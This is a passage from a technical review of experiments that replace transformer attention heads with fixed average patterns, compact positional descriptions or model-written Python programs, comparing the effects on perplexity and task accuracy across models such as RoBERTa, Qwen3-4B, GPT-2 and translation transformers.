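The average patterns do more than direct attention to nearby words. The Toeplitz pattern also does that, but it scores only 0.77 on entity recognition, compared with 0.89 for the averages, and does no better than zero attention on CoLA. One likely reason is that the averages preserve differences between heads. If one head normally supplies the previous word and another the next word, the later layers have learned to use them differently, and giving every head the same pattern disrupts this.

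Hassid and colleagues also tried training the fixed patterns on labelled examples. Training from the averages raised CoLA from 0.31 to 0.34 and MNLI from 0.69 to 0.72, and changed the other scores by at most 0.01. Training from the Toeplitz pattern left CoLA at 0.08. They point out that better fixed patterns than the averages may exist, so their results could overstate how much the models need input-dependent attention. The small gains from training suggest that such patterns would be hard to find without changing the rest of the model.

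In RoBERTa-base, about 90% of the average patterns have a diagonal component, in which tokens attend to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% put most of their weight on the special tokens at the start and end of the text, and some do both. These figures help explain why the averages work so well, but a head whose average has a diagonal isn't necessarily positional. If a head always gives 0.3 of its attention to the previous token and the other 0.7 to tokens that change with the text, its average will have a clear diagonal and a faint background, even though most of its attention depends on content.

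Patterns on individual texts look less regular. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the patterns of fine-tuned BERT models (pretrained models trained further on one task). Depending on the task, it placed 32% to 61% of them in a category for highly variable patterns with no distinct structure. The model is different and the classification is rough, but the result suggests that averaging removes a good deal of variation.

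### Stronger models lose more

The models that did best with real attention tended to lose the most when every attention pattern was fixed. Average losses ranged from roughly 4% to 11%. Hassid and colleagues suggest that stronger models may perform better partly because they make better use of input-dependent attention.

The two sizes of RoBERTa fit this suggestion. With their real attention patterns, the base model averages 0.81 over the six tasks and the large model 0.83. With fixed patterns, both average 0.75, so the large model loses its whole advantage. But the large model also has 24 layers instead of 12, so small errors from the fixed patterns can accumulate over more layers. The comparison across all six models is also hard to interpret, because DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT differ in more than how they use attention, and six models from three families are too few to separate the possible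 causes.

Some independent evidence comes from LLaMA, a family of models that generate text. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested how well three simple patterns account for these models' attention: attending to the first word, the previous word and the current word. The patterns explained less of the attention in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, mainly in the deeper layers, and the trend continued at 30 billion. This agrees with the idea that stronger models route information more flexibly. However, Gao and colleagues measured only the attention patterns, on sentences of about ten words, and did not test whether the models needed them. They also left out the start token, where attention sinks usually form.

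### Does attention matter little?

Hassid and colleagues conclude from the 8% average that attention is less important to these models than researchers had thought. They measured something narrower, because their fixed-pattern models still use attention to move information between tokens. On entity recognition, removing that movement lowers the score by 35 points, while fixing the routes lowers it by 3. Many of the routes can therefore stay the same for every input, at least for these tasks and with this classifier.

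The classifier could make the losses look smaller than they are. It reads every layer, so it can rely on early layers, where few errors have accumulated, even if the later ones no longer work properly. On the four GLUE tasks, it also combines information from different words itself, which is why a model with no attention can still reach 0.66 on MNLI. Because it trains after the replacement, it can also adapt to the altered vectors. Guan and colleagues did not allow this adaptation, and their losses were far larger, although their uniform patterns were also much worse substitutes.

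Several of the tasks also require little knowledge of how words relate to one another. Pham and colleagues shuffled the words in sentences that fine-tuned models had classified correctly. The models were still correct about 84% of the time on SST-2 and MRPC, but only 51% of the time on CoLA, where guessing would give 50%. A film review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive in any word order, but grammaticality depends on the order. Fixed patterns leave the word order intact and preserve some of the local structure that CoLA requires. Still, small losses on SST-2 and MRPC are weak evidence about tasks that need more precise routing.

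Hassid and colleagues computed each average from the task's own training texts, but the scores depend little on this choice. When they instead used averages from MNLI for the other five tasks, no RoBERTa-base score changed by more than 0.01.

The results for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa may not hold for models that generate text, which can attend only to earlier tokens. Li and colleagues have since applied the same averaging to such models, including Qwen3-4B. Fixing 10% of that model's heads without retraining lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 points. The results for the three earlier models also do not show how well a model could learn if its attention patterns were fixed from the start of training.

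### Predicting masked words

Performance fell more on predicting masked words, the task BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa were originally trained on. Hassid and colleagues tested the base models on Wikipedia articles and reported the negative logarithm of perplexity. The scores were around −2 at first and fell by 1 to 1.5 when every attention pattern was fixed. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity rose from about 7 to between 20 and 33.

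The researchers doubt that predicting masked words requires more input-dependent attention than the other tasks. They suggest that the models are so specialised in this task that they adapt poorly to any change when performing it. To test this, they repeated the experiment with ELECTRA, a similar model trained to detect which words in a text another network had replaced. ELECTRA's score fell by only 0.44, while on MNLI it behaved much like the other models.

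ELECTRA is hard to compare with the other models, though, because it was poor at the task to begin with. Its starting score of −3.51 was about as low as the worst final score among the others, so it may simply have had less room to fall. Masked-word prediction should also depend heavily on attention, because the vector at a masked position starts out with no information about the missing word and all the evidence has to come from other tokens. In part-of-speech tagging, by contrast, a word's own vector is often enough, and RoBERTa-base gets 0.87 with no attention. Measuring each model's score with zero attention would help separate these explanations, since it would show how far each score could fall.

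## Freezing low-variance heads while a language model trains

Li and colleagues fixed attention patterns partway through training in models that generate text, then let training continue, whereas Hassid and colleagues fixed them in models that had finished training. Li and colleagues did this to save computation, since a head with a stored pattern doesn't have to compute queries, keys or a softmax. Fixing a quarter of the heads made training updates roughly 6% faster in their main tests. The experiments also help with interpretation because they separate the damage a fixed pattern does immediately from the damage that remains after the rest of the model has adjusted.

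The main model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads, and it processes 4,096 tokens at a time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model normally for 2,500 of its 5,000 updates.
2. Run it on 32 stretches of text and record every head's attention pattern.
3. Score all 144 heads by how much their patterns vary, and select the 36 that vary least.
4. Replace each selected head's pattern with its average, and hold that constant.
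5. Train for the remaining 2,500 updates. The selected heads' value and output matrices keep learning, as does the rest of the model.

### Two measures of how much a pattern varies

The score in step 3 is the variance of the pattern:

variance score = 1 / ((N − 1)T²) · Σₙ ‖Aₙ − Ā‖²

Here Aₙ is the head's pattern on text n, Ā is its average over N texts of T tokens, and the double bars denote the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Ā has the smallest average squared error of any fixed pattern, so the score measures the error that remains with the best fixed pattern.

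Li and colleagues also tried a score based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares each row with its average as two probability distributions:

KL score = 1 / (NT) · Σₙ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aₙ(i, j) log(Aₙ(i, j) / Ā(i, j))

Both scores are zero for a head whose pattern never changes, but they can differ greatly for other heads. The table compares three invented heads, each measured on one row in two texts.

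| Change from the first text to the second | Squared distance between the rows | Average KL divergence from the mean row |
|---|---|---|
| All attention moves from one token to another | 2 | 0.69 |
| Attention moves from 100 tokens to 100 others | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Weight on the previous token falls from 1 to 0.8, and another token gets 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The first two heads both switch to entirely different tokens, but the squared distance is only 200 × 0.01² = 0.02 for the head with diffuse attention. The KL divergence is log 2 for both because every token that a head attends to gets twice its average weight. The third head is close to a pure previous-token head, yet its squared distance is four times that of the diffuse head.

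A low variance score may still be a good guide to which attention patterns a model doesn't need to compute, even if those patterns respond to the text. Replacing a row a with its average ā changes the head's output by Σ(aⱼ − āⱼ)vⱼ, where vⱼ is the value at token j. Suppose the values vary independently around a common mean, with variance σ², and are independent of the weights. The common mean cancels because both rows sum to one, so the expected squared change in the output is σ² Σ(aⱼ − āⱼ)², which is proportional to the squared distance between the rows. Under these assumptions, a head that averages the values of 100 tokens would produce a similar output if it averaged 100 others instead. Real values are not independent, so this is only a rough argument, but it fits the results below.

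### One preference for position and one for distance

A full pattern for 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million weights. Li and colleagues store a much shorter description of each fixed head:

P(i, j) = exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j)) / Z(i)

α(j) is the head's score for position j, and ρ(i − j) is its score for tokens at that distance from the query token i. Z(i) is the sum of the exponentials over all tokens up to i, and dividing by it makes each row sum to one. The description uses only 8,192 numbers.

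For example, suppose a head gives the first token and the previous token each four times as much attention as every other token.

| Reading token | Weight on token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For token 2, the first token is also the previous one, so the factors multiply to 16 and that token gets 16/17 of the attention. From token 3 onwards, the two factors apply to different tokens, so each reduces the other token's share.

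The fitting procedure adjusts the curves α and ρ until the compact pattern gives each position and each distance the same total attention as the head's average pattern. It skips a head if the fit is too poor. Replacing the full average with the compact version changed final perplexity by less than 0.014%, so two curves are enough to describe the average routing of these heads. But they describe only the average, and a smooth, diffuse average is easy to fit whatever the head does on individual texts.

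### How much perplexity rises

Final perplexity rises only slightly when training continues after the replacement. The table lists the increases relative to a model that kept ordinary attention throughout.

| Model | Tokens processed at a time | 25% of heads fixed | 50% of heads fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 4,096 | 0.77% | 2.49% |
| 124 million parameters | 8,192 | 0.58% | 2.06% |
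| 124 million parameters | 16,384 | 0.45% | 1.79% |
| 1 billion parameters | 8,192 | 0.51% | 2.03% |

In the first row, fixing 25% of the heads raises perplexity from 23.86 to 24.05. Fixing twice as many raises it by three to four times as much, partly because the additional heads have more variable patterns. The figures for the smaller model are averages of three training runs, while those for the larger model come from only one.

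The harm from fixing heads depends on which heads are chosen. In a separate set of runs, fixing the 25% of heads with the lowest variance made the model 0.66% worse, while fixing randomly chosen heads from the same layers made it 1.28% worse, even though each of those heads was also fixed to its own average. Choosing heads by KL score was worse than choosing them by variance in all six comparisons. With 25% of heads fixed, for example, the model was 1.07% worse when they were chosen by KL score and 0.67% worse when they were chosen by variance.

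The same ranking held in Qwen3-4B, an already trained model that Li and colleagues tested without retraining. The table gives the average change in accuracy across five tasks, in percentage points.

| Heads chosen by | 10% fixed | 20% fixed | 30% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance score | −0.37 | −1.79 | −4.79 |
| KL score | −3.27 | −12.11 | −12.44 |

With 30% of the heads frozen, chosen for their low variance, accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 84.5% to 73.1%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it fell only from 74.9% to 73.6%. Finding an answer in a passage plausibly needs more text-dependent routing than recalling how objects behave, but five tasks are too few to establish this.

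At 10%, the heads chosen by variance had a median KL score of 0.58, compared with 0.30 for the heads chosen by KL. So the heads that could be fixed with less harm to Qwen3-4B were, by the KL measure, the ones whose attention depended more on the text.

### Most of the damage disappears with further training

The timing of the replacement has a much larger effect than the choice of heads. These runs replaced the attention patterns of 25% of the heads in the 124-million-parameter model with fixed ones at different points in training.

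| Share of training completed | Updates remaining | Rise in final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,750 | 0.72% |
| 40% | 3,000 | 0.72% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.66% |
| 60% | 2,000 | 0.71% |
| 75% | 1,250 | 0.94% |
| 100% | 0 | 8.17% |

Fixing the heads after training raises final perplexity more than ten times as much as fixing them at any point up to 60% of the way through. The immediate increase is considerable at every stage, growing from 2.7% a quarter of the way through training to 8.0% at the end. In one test, fixing 36 heads at the midpoint raised perplexity by 5.1% at once, but the increase had shrunk to 0.67% by the end of training. Much of the recovery is quick. When the heads were fixed a quarter of the way through, the immediate increase was equivalent to about 0.027 in the training loss (the negative log-probability of the next token), and 200 updates later the gap was about 0.006.

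A small final penalty therefore shows that a model can learn to work well with these patterns fixed, but the original variation may still have been useful. Suppose one head attends to the subject of a sentence, which helps the model choose between "walk" and "walks". Fixing that head's pattern makes those predictions worse at first. If another head already attends to the subject for a different purpose, it can learn to pass on whether the subject is plural, and the final perplexity will barely reflect the change to the first head. The text-dependent routing has then moved to the second head. Li and colleagues did not trace whether other heads took over in this way in their models, so how often it happened is unknown.

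Once the model had adapted, the content of the fixed pattern mattered surprisingly little. The researchers tried five kinds of pattern on the same heads, including one with random preferences for positions and distances. At 25%, the penalties all lay between 0.66% and 0.78%, with the head's own average doing best or nearly best. Because a random pattern did almost as well as the head's own average, the low penalty can't be evidence that the average captured what the head was doing. Random preferences still spread attention over many tokens, so they may resemble these particular heads more than the word "random" suggests.

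A network can recover most of a lost function with further training, so a recovered score doesn't show that the removed parts were idle. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained a small relative of BERT to recognise names, then removed the half of its neurons most associated with place names. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915, and the concept had partly moved to earlier layers.

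Some compensation needs no retraining. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) disrupted individual heads in Pythia-1B and found that the rest of the model often made up for part of the loss. In pruned models, *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found signs that a surviving head in a circuit for comparing years took on a larger causal role as other heads in the circuit failed. The immediate drop in performance from fixing a head can thus understate how much the head contributed. It can also overstate it, because later layers were trained with the head's usual output and any change, useful or not, may disrupt them. I would still treat the immediate drop as better evidence about the original model than the final drop, which is measured on a different model.

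Sets of heads rank differently by the immediate damage from fixing them than by the damage left after further training. Li and colleagues also selected the heads that, when fixed one at a time, least changed the direction of the residual stream. Fixing that set did less immediate damage than fixing the low-variance set (4.1% against 5.1%), but more after further training (0.79% against 0.67%).

Models can also learn to work with fixed routing from the start of training. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained models with 500 million parameters whose queries and keys came from a single fixed text, or from random vectors, so that every input got the same attention patterns. Perplexity was 38.1 with ordinary attention, 79 to 85 with fixed patterns in every layer, and 38.5 to 39.3 with fixed patterns in every second layer. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict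 the last word of a passage from its wider context, accuracy was 22.9% with ordinary attention, about 1% with fixed patterns in every layer, and 20% to 22% with them in every second layer. A transformer apparently needs text-dependent routing in some layers, but which layers have it can vary a good deal.

### The selected heads average broadly over the text

In the 124-million-parameter model, most of the 36 heads selected for their stable patterns have diffuse attention and are not previous-token heads. Between 21 and 24 of the 36 are in the first four layers. The table compares the selected heads with unselected heads, which are weighted to match the selected heads' distribution over layers.

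| | Selected heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy (1 means perfectly even attention) | 0.837 | 0.678 |
| Attention on the latest 64 tokens, including the current one | 19.0% | 40.7% |

For a token that can attend to 3,000 tokens, an entropy of 0.837 corresponds to even attention over roughly 800 of them, and 0.678 to roughly 230. The selected heads favour nearby tokens somewhat, since even attention would put only about 2% on the latest 64. The first token gets just 0.02% of their attention, so these heads do not rely on an attention sink.

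The bias of the variance score only partly explains which heads were selected. Li and colleagues fixed heads one at a time and found a correlation of 0.72 between a head's variance and how much fixing it immediately hurt the model's performance. The correlation was still 0.54 after they controlled for layer and entropy. The concentration in early layers may also be specific to this model. In Qwen3-4B, the 115 heads with the lowest variance were spread over the whole depth, with 37 in the first third of the layers, 31 in the second and 47 in the last.

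A head that averages broadly over a text can give later layers information about the text's topic without selecting particular words. In a recipe, it would mix the values of words such as "flour", "oven" and "minutes", while in a contract the same weights would produce a different mixture. This is a guess about these heads, because Li and colleagues did not investigate their linguistic function. However, the first layer in Gibson and colleagues' small networks worked similarly early in training.

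*Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) uses a different measure and finds a different kind of head. It tests whether a head's average attention pattern stays the same when shifted along the text, as it does if attention depends only on the distance between tokens. Only 7 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small passed, including head 11 of layer 4, the clear previous-token head. Without retraining, replacing all seven with patterns that depend only on distance raised perplexity by 2.5%, and replacing the best six raised it by 0.3%.

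Thornton also replaced the attention patterns of the seven heads that failed the test most clearly with each head's own average, and perplexity did not rise. Giving the same heads uniform attention raised it by 89%, so the model depends on them. These tests used only a handful of short texts, but they are another case where replacing a head's pattern with its mean does little harm even though the head is not positional.

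### What the fixed heads still contribute

Removing the selected heads harmed the model more than fixing their attention patterns, so the fixed heads still help somewhat by mixing the current text's values. When Li and colleagues removed the same heads at the midpoint and trained the model on the same number of tokens, performance worsened by 0.81% at 25% and 3.03% at 50%, compared with 0.66% and 2.50% for fixing.

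The difference is modest, though. Removing 25% of the heads halfway through training makes the final model less than 1% worse, and fixing them instead avoids less than a fifth of that penalty. It is hard to infer much about any particular head from a penalty this small. Removing heads also saves more computation. When all models trained for the same amount of time instead of on the same number of tokens, the pruned model completed more updates and did better than the one with fixed heads.

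Fixed mixing made a larger difference in the models that Xue and colleagues trained from scratch. They replaced attention in every second layer with a network of equal size that processes each token separately, and perplexity was 45.8, compared with 38.5 to 39.3 when those layers used fixed attention patterns. The remaining attention layers could make up for the loss of flexible routing in the other layers, but much less well for the loss of all information movement between tokens there.

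Heads with stable attention patterns are not always the safest to remove. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues intervened after all 5,000 updates, then trained for another 2,500. Fixing the low-variance heads worsened performance by 1.6%, and removing them worsened it by 2.0%. Performance fell by only 1.3% when they instead removed heads whose outputs could be scaled with little effect on the loss. The two selection methods agreed on 19 to 21 of the 36 heads. All these declines were larger than those from intervening at the midpoint, although the model had just as many updates left to adapt. The much lower learning rate probably made adaptation harder.

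*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that input-dependent attention is useful for looking things up. In its task, a model sees pairs of symbols and must later give the partner of each one. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the queries A, C, F, E and B should produce 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The distance between a query and its answer changes from one sequence to the next, so a fixed attention pattern cannot track it. Small attention models with vectors of 64 numbers solved the task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. Models that mix tokens with fixed weights needed vectors at least as long as the sequence.

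Li and colleagues trained the models from their later experiment on this task with eight pairs per sequence, then tested them with more pairs. They used versions of the models that had trained for the same amount of time before learning the task. The table gives average accuracy over three pretrained models of each kind.

| Model | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 99.6% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 26.2% |
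| Low-variance heads fixed | 99.7% | 91.1% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| Low-variance heads removed | 99.7% | 85.4% | 52.3% | 29.0% |
| Least influential heads removed | 99.6% | 80.8% | 48.0% | 26.6% |

With 64 pairs, the model with fixed heads is about twice as accurate as the others. Removing the same heads gives only 29.0% accuracy, so the fixed heads must help. They can't do the text-dependent part of the lookup, so the 108 heads with ordinary attention must do it. The fixed heads are also too diffuse to serve as the previous-token heads of a normal induction circuit. Their advantage over ordinary attention needs a separate explanation, because the ordinary model kept all its heads.

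The benefit varies widely between experiments. Models with heads fixed at the midpoint of training reached 28.3% accuracy at 64 pairs, compared with 23.5% for models with ordinary attention, but this gap is close to the uncertainty of the averages. On longer sequences with only eight pairs, the pruned models did slightly better than the model with fixed heads.

Li and colleagues also fixed heads in a single model that had already learned the lookup task. At 32 pairs, its accuracy was 47.1% before the change, 48.8% with the heads fixed, and 60.8% with them removed. The ranking then changed repeatedly over 500 further updates. If fixing heads helped only by preserving what they already did for this task, it should have beaten removal here too. The benefit of fixing more likely depends on what the other heads learn when they train alongside fixed ones.

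## Replacing attention heads with short Python programs

The average pattern of an attention head is a large table of numbers, and even the compact version that Li and colleagues stored contains 8,192. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead describe each head with a short Python program that people can read and that can run inside the model in place of the head's own routing. Because the program takes the text as input, it can describe a head that attends to punctuation as well as one that always attends to the first token.

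### How a language model writes the programs

Hayes and colleagues covered every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and record each head's attention patterns.
2. Keep the strongest 2.5% of the weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt.
3. Ask another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for a Python function that takes a text and returns a predicted pattern.
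4. Show Claude the texts on which its program does best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version fits better on held-out stories.
5. When every head has a program, try the whole library on each head and assign the program that fits best.

The library contains 1,664 programs, one written for each head, and cost about $150 to produce.

The short list in step 2 can leave out part of what a head does. On an 80-token text, a head with a causal mask has 3,240 weights, and the strongest 2.5% are 81 weights, about one per reading token. If the head has a strong attention sink, nearly all 81 will be on the first token, and Claude will see little of the head's attention to other tokens.

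### Readable routing is not always fixed routing

*Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments* (Hayes, Andreas and Li) gives three example programs from an earlier stage of the project. All three let tokens attend to later tokens, so they suit BERT rather than GPT-2.

| What the program predicts | What it needs to know | Same pattern on all texts of one length? |
|---|---|---|
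| Each token reads the next token | The number of tokens | Yes |
| Each token reads all later punctuation, or itself if there is none | Which tokens are punctuation | No |
| Each word reads the words it is grammatically linked to | The grammar of the sentence | No |

Only the first program describes an input-independent pattern. The other two are just as short, but the routing they describe changes with the text.

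The grammar program gets its analysis from spaCy, a language-processing library whose parser is a trained model. It can therefore show which grammatical links a head follows, but not how the head computes them. The code also wrongly assumes that each word is one token, so a word that splits into two tokens shifts every later link. Anyone who reads the program can spot this mistake, which is an advantage over a table of weights.

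### How closely the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues measure the fit with intersection over union (IoU). For a real pattern A and a predicted pattern Â, summing over all entries,

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose a token gives two other tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1 and 0. The smaller of the actual and predicted weights for each token add up to 0.9 + 0 = 0.9, and the larger ones add up to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the IoU is 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%. In general, if a program puts a share d of the attention on the wrong tokens, the IoU is (1 − d) / (1 + d). The last column of the table uses this formula.

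| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of the best programs | Misplaced attention at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 69% | 18% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 79% | 12% |

BERT's scores are lower, which Hayes and colleagues attribute to its more complex, two-way attention. Scores also vary widely between heads. Some programs reach 99%, but a substantial fraction of heads stay below 40%.

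Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles. The evidence for this trend is thin, since it comes from three models and the paper's appendix calls Llama's matches moderate and GPT-2's strong, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

### Which programs appear in which layers

Claude sorted the programs into six categories, which Hayes and colleagues plotted by layer without giving percentages. In GPT-2, programs that mainly read the first token dominate the early layers, and syntactic programs take a larger share of the middle layers. TinyLlama is broadly similar. In Llama, a few recurring programs account for most heads in almost every layer.

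These plots don't show how many heads are input-independent. GPT-2's early layers are the hardest to fit, so a first-token program may just be the best of several poor matches there. In Llama, many heads in the first-token category occasionally behave differently, in ways that may depend on the text.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) classified the 30 heads it ranked highest in each of three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each model, 20 to 23 of these heads attended mainly to the previous or current token, and at most 6 attended to the first token. In the largest model, however, the number of first-token heads grew from 3 in the top 30 to 20 in the top 80, so the proportions depend heavily on where the ranking is cut off.

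*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey that grouped millions of attention patterns from code-writing models by visual similarity. It doesn't count positional heads. When the researchers fed the models random tokens instead of Java code, few of the recurring shapes remained, so many of them probably depend on the text.

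### Running the programs inside the model

A program can match a head's pattern and still miss the few weights that matter. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the heads' patterns with the programs' outputs while the models ran, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, on the same collection of stories that Claude had worked from. Pairs of heads and programs with a higher IoU tended to have a smaller rise in perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

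For comparison, Li and colleagues raised perplexity by 8.17% when they replaced the attention patterns of 25% of the heads in a trained model with each head's average pattern. They used a different model and different texts, and chose heads with low variance, so the two figures don't show which method is better. But giving a program access to the text clearly doesn't guarantee that it can replace a head with only a small rise in perplexity.

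The models did better on six multiple-choice tests of science, physical, social and causal reasoning, where replacing 30% to 40% of the heads caused no significant drop in performance in any of the four models. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs can almost completely reproduce the function of that many heads.

### Do the programs only match heads at rest?

Attention sinks, where heads put most of their attention on the first token, could produce much of this result. If a head gives the first token 88% of its attention, a program that always predicts the first token scores 0.88 / 1.12, or 79%, which equals the mean for Llama. If the head is inactive, replacing its attention pattern is harmless, but the match shows only that the head is inactive. Stronger sinks in the larger models would also be enough to raise those models' scores.

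A program can also score well without capturing how a head's attention depends on the text. Gemma's apostrophe head attends to the start token unless the previous token is an apostrophe. If it did this perfectly and 2 tokens in 100 followed an apostrophe, a program that always predicted the start token would score 96% despite missing the head's only known function.

Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs are simple, and that some models answered questions better after programs replaced a small share of their heads. They suggest that this may be similar to pruning, or removing, heads. Deleting a head helps to show whether the model needs its output. If it does, deletion should do more damage than replacing the head with a good program.

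The programs did far better than a simple positional pattern. When Hayes and colleagues used such a pattern instead, TinyLlama's perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after they had replaced only 5% of its heads. But part of that damage may occur because the wrong pattern makes normally inactive heads add values to their output, as with Guan and colleagues' uniform patterns. Doing better than such a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the programs captured what the heads do.

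Multiple-choice tests miss too much damage to settle the question. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted the heads that attend most to the start token and did not retrain the models. The table shows the effect of deleting 12.5% of the heads in two models.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice tests | 64.8% → 64.1% | 64.9% → 64.3% |
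| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 39.2% → 26.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Perplexity | 10.2 → 11.3 | 17.3 → 19.9 |

The eight tests include three of the six that Hayes and colleagues used, and deleting the sink heads hardly changes the average score. Good scores after replacing heads with programs are therefore weak evidence that the programs work. But the same deletion more than halves Qwen's ability to solve mathematics problems, so its sink heads cannot all be idle. In mathematics, the model must write a solution many tokens long, and a head that is idle for most of those tokens may be needed for a few.

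A head that attends to tokens other than the first can still be inactive if their values are small. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models, and measures based on the size of a head's output worked best for most models. Switching off more than 12% of heads on average, chosen separately for each input, kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within one percentage point. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed, on average, more than 7% of the inactive heads. A program fitted only to attention patterns can't identify these heads either, because the patterns don't include the size of the values.

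How well a program fits a head also depends on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that the Llama 2-7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia articles matters for code, since setting its values to zero makes predictions on code much worse. Claude saw only simple stories, and a program that always attends to the first token might have fitted this head very well on them.

### Programs written for other heads

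The program that best fits a head is often one that Claude wrote for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe several heads.

A program's name and comments are not evidence about the head it is matched to. Suppose Claude writes a program for a head that links verbs to their subjects, and the program sends every other token to the first one. That program might get the top score on a sink head, which attends mostly to the first token, because most tokens are not verbs. Its comments about grammar would then be wrong for that head, even though its predictions are mostly right.

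If a previous-token program written for one head also predicts another head's attention on new texts, it correctly describes both heads. But with hundreds of candidates, several programs with different rules may fit a head about equally well on ordinary stories. To choose between them, a researcher could write texts on which their predictions differ, such as sentences with the verb moved or removed, and check which program predicts the head's attention.

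### What a routing program leaves to the network

Even a program with a perfect score specifies only where a head reads, and the network still computes the values the head moves. Two heads could share the program "read the previous token" while one passes on grammatical number and the other topic.

The program also skips the steps the model uses to compute its routing. An induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head to mark what came before each token. A program replacing the induction head could directly search the text for an earlier copy of the current token and select the token after it. The model might behave the same after the replacement, but the program would describe the result of the two-head circuit without explaining how the circuit produces it.

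Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to describe what a head writes as well as where it reads. They use sparse autoencoders, which represent a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Under one rule for a head in GPT-2's first layer, a particular output feature becomes active if the current token is "then" and "If" appears earlier. Around 100 such rules describe most features well, but features in later layers are generally harder to fit and need more rules.

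Their rules assume that the feature that attracts attention also determines the output. Friedman and colleagues point out that this can fail for a positional head. If an output feature is active whenever the previous word is an adjective, the head attends by position, but the value depends on the word's meaning. A program could then describe the head's routing exactly without mentioning adjectives.

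## Which tasks a transformer can learn when its routing is fixed and random

Researchers can also fix a model's routing before training, so that the rest of the network has to learn to work with it. This shows which tasks a transformer can learn without being able to change where it reads from.

### Hand-written patterns in translation

A translation transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Each uses attention within its own language. The decoder also uses cross-attention to attend to the source sentence.

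Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with hand-written patterns. Three of these attend to the current, previous or next token, and the others spread their attention over a wider stretch of the sentence. English-to-German quality fell from 25.02 to 24.63 BLEU, and it was 24.64 when they fixed the eighth head too. With 133,000 training sentences, seven fixed heads raised Vietnamese-to-English quality from 26.15 to 29.16 BLEU. The fixed heads may have helped there because the dataset was too small for the model to learn even simple positional patterns.

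The one learned head still helped to distinguish between word senses. When Raganato and colleagues switched it off in a German-to-English model with a one-layer decoder, accuracy at recognising the right translation of an ambiguous word fell from 79.3% to 76.1%.

In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) fixed self-attention in both the source and target languages. Each head's weights followed a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token. They then also fixed cross-attention, centring each curve on the corresponding point in the source sentence. The table gives BLEU scores.

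| Translation from English | Ordinary attention | Fixed within each language | Cross-attention also fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To German (small dataset) | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| To Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| To French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Word order probably explains much of the difficulty with cross-attention. In "Ich habe das Buch gelesen" ("I have read the book"), the fifth German word translates the third English one. Describing the book as "very old" moves "gelesen" to seventh place but leaves "read" in third, so no fixed pattern can attend to "read" correctly in both sentences. The loss is largest for Japanese, whose word order differs most from English, though the datasets also differ. A single learned head in the last decoder layer recovers most of the loss for German and Japanese, and a little under half of it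 for French.

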